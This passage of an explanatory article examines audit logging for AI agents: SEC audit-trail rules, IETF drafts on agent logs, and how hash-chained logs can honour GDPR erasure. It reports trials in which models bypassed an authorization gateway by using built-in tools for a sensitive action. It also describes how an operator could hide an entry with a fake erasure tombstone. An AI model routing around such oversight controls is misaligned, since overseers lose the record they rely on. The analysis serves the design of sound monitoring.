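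The SEC requires the audit trail to identify the individual who changed a record only where that applies, because a commenter pointed out that automated systems often change records without a person. If an AI agent edits a trade record, the audit trail must show when, but the rule doesn't explicitly require the firm to log which model made the change or who gave the instruction. The requirement covers only the final versions of records that other SEC rules prescribe. For example, a firm needs an audit trail for its daily list of trades, but not for each version of the list during the day.

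The amendments also made outside access optional. Previously, a third party had to be able to download the firm's electronic records and had to promise to supply them to regulators. Now one of the firm's own executives can make that promise instead. This saves money and still gives regulators a named person to hold responsible, but that person works for the firm being examined.

### Two Internet-Drafts on agent logs

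An Internet-Draft is a working document of the IETF that is valid for at most six months. Each draft carries a standard notice that it may be cited only as "work in progress". A working group that adopts a draft agrees to develop it but does not necessarily accept its contents. Software described as following the draft has to meet each requirement marked with a capitalised MUST, but Zhao notes that these requirements create no legal duty.

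AIMS grew out of *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (2026), a draft by Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, whose employers include Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on how programs identify themselves to one another, adopted the draft, and AIMS replaced it in September 2026. The last version before adoption gave its intended status as "informational". If that doesn't change, AIMS, which is still a draft, would be published as guidance rather than as an internet standard.

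Section 11 of AIMS requires every audit record to be tamper-evident and to contain at least seven fields. According to Zhao, these include the action an agent requested but not the arguments that determine its effect, such as an email's recipient. A log could therefore meet the minimum, and pass every test for tampering, without showing whether an agent emailed a report to the press or to the firm's lawyers. AIMS also leaves each operator to write the policy that an auditor would check the log against.

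Sharif's draft had no working group behind it and was due to expire on 29 September 2026. It specifies a format with eleven compulsory fields in each record, including the hash of the previous record. Signatures are optional and are made with the agent's own key. The last record of a session should contain the number of records, which makes a shortened log easier to spot.

To protect privacy, the format records inputs, outputs and tool parameters only as hashes. An auditor would see that the agent had used the mail tool but would need another record to identify the recipient. If the mail gateway logged the same parameters, she could hash them the same way and compare the hashes. The draft also forbids gaps in the log and backdated timestamps. These safeguards are procedural, because they work only if the software that writes the log follows them.

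### Erasing data without breaking the chain

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. An append-only log seems to make that impossible, since removing an entry breaks the hash chain. One exception to the right applies while a law obliges a firm to keep the data, so the conflict increases when that obligation ends. Sharif recommends keeping the logs of high-risk systems for twelve months, and a firm that did so would need another legal ground for the months beyond its statutory duty.

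A log can avoid the conflict if its chain never depends on readable personal data:

1. The operator creates a separate encryption key for each person and encrypts the contents of that person's entries, the payloads, with it.
2. The hash chain covers a hash of each encrypted payload, along with non-personal details such as the type of action.
3. When a person has a right to erasure, the operator destroys that person's key.
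4. The payloads become unreadable everywhere, including in old backups. The chain still verifies because nothing under its hashes has changed.

The operator has to destroy every copy of the key, which is as difficult here as it is in forward-secure logging.

*aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a related design, a gateway that sits between an agent and its tools and allows or refuses each tool call that comes through it. The gateway runs on a machine for which the agent has no credentials. It records every decision as a row in a hash-chained audit log. The hashes cover fields such as the decision and a digest of the content, but not the content itself, which is stored in separate encrypted columns. When a row passes its retention date, the gateway empties those columns, marks the row as redacted, and adds a new row recording the redaction. It never deletes the original row.

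Kodathala calls this "crypto-erasure", a term that usually means destroying keys, but as he describes it, aiAuthZ deletes the encrypted data and keeps the key. One master key protects all the sensitive columns, so destroying it would erase everybody's data. Because the key is kept, anyone who has it and an old backup of the database could still read a payload that the gateway had cleared, so an operator would have to clear the backups as well.

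Kodathala reports that all 58 of the gateway's software tests passed, including tests of redaction and of edits to the log. Those tests show that the program works as he intended, but they don't establish that it would withstand an attacker. He acknowledges that, as with any hash chain, only an outside copy of the head would reveal a complete rewrite of the log. The log also covers only calls that reach the gateway. In trials with two agent systems whose built-in tools were still enabled, the model used those tools for the sensitive action and never called the gateway.

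Sharif instead replaces an erased record with a "tombstone", which keeps the record's number, its time and the hash of the record before it, and adds the reason for the deletion. The erased record's hash no longer matches the tombstone's contents, so the tombstone stores the old hash separately and the checking software accepts it.

A dishonest operator could replace the entry about the press address with a tombstone that cites an erasure request, and the chain would still pass verification. An auditor would see that an entry had gone but couldn't tell from the log whether anyone had asked for its removal. She couldn't rely on the stated reason either, because the next record still contains the hash of the original entry, and no hash in the chain covers the tombstone's text. Kodathala's extra row is better because it records the redaction in the chain. In either design, the operator should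 have to keep the erasure request, or proof that the retention period had ended, where the auditor can check it.

### Whether a remaining hash is personal data

A hash may reveal the data it came from, even though it can't be decrypted. If a log entry stores the plain hash of a recipient's email address, a firm with 50,000 clients can hash all their addresses in well under a second and find the match. A short message such as "yes, send it" is also easy to guess. A long attachment is safer, because nobody can test a guess without a copy of the file.

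Under the GDPR, information is personal data if it relates to a person who can reasonably be identified. A hash that the firm can match to a client usually qualifies, particularly if the row also contains a user's account name. Sharif accepts that records may contain personal data "even in hashed form" and would require operators to replace such records with tombstones within 30 days of a request. But the tombstone keeps a hash of the whole erased record. Anyone who guessed the missing fields could use that hash to confirm the guess, so a tombstone may not complete the erasure.

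The usual remedy is to add a long random value r to the message m before hashing, so that the log keeps H(r ‖ m) instead of H(m). While the operator has r, an auditor can check a message against the log. Once the operator destroys r, nobody can test guesses at the message, because each guess would also require the right r. The auditor can also no longer match the erased entry to the gateway's copy of the email, so the operator should wait to destroy r until any audit of that period is over. A recipient who had received her own copy of r could still prove that her email was in the log.

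Whether the remaining value is personal data can depend on who holds it. In September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that data with the identifying details removed is not necessarily personal data for everyone. An operator that kept r could still link the hash to a client. A witness that had only the log's Merkle root would have a much stronger argument that it held no personal data, because it would need other hashes from the tree to test a guess about one email.
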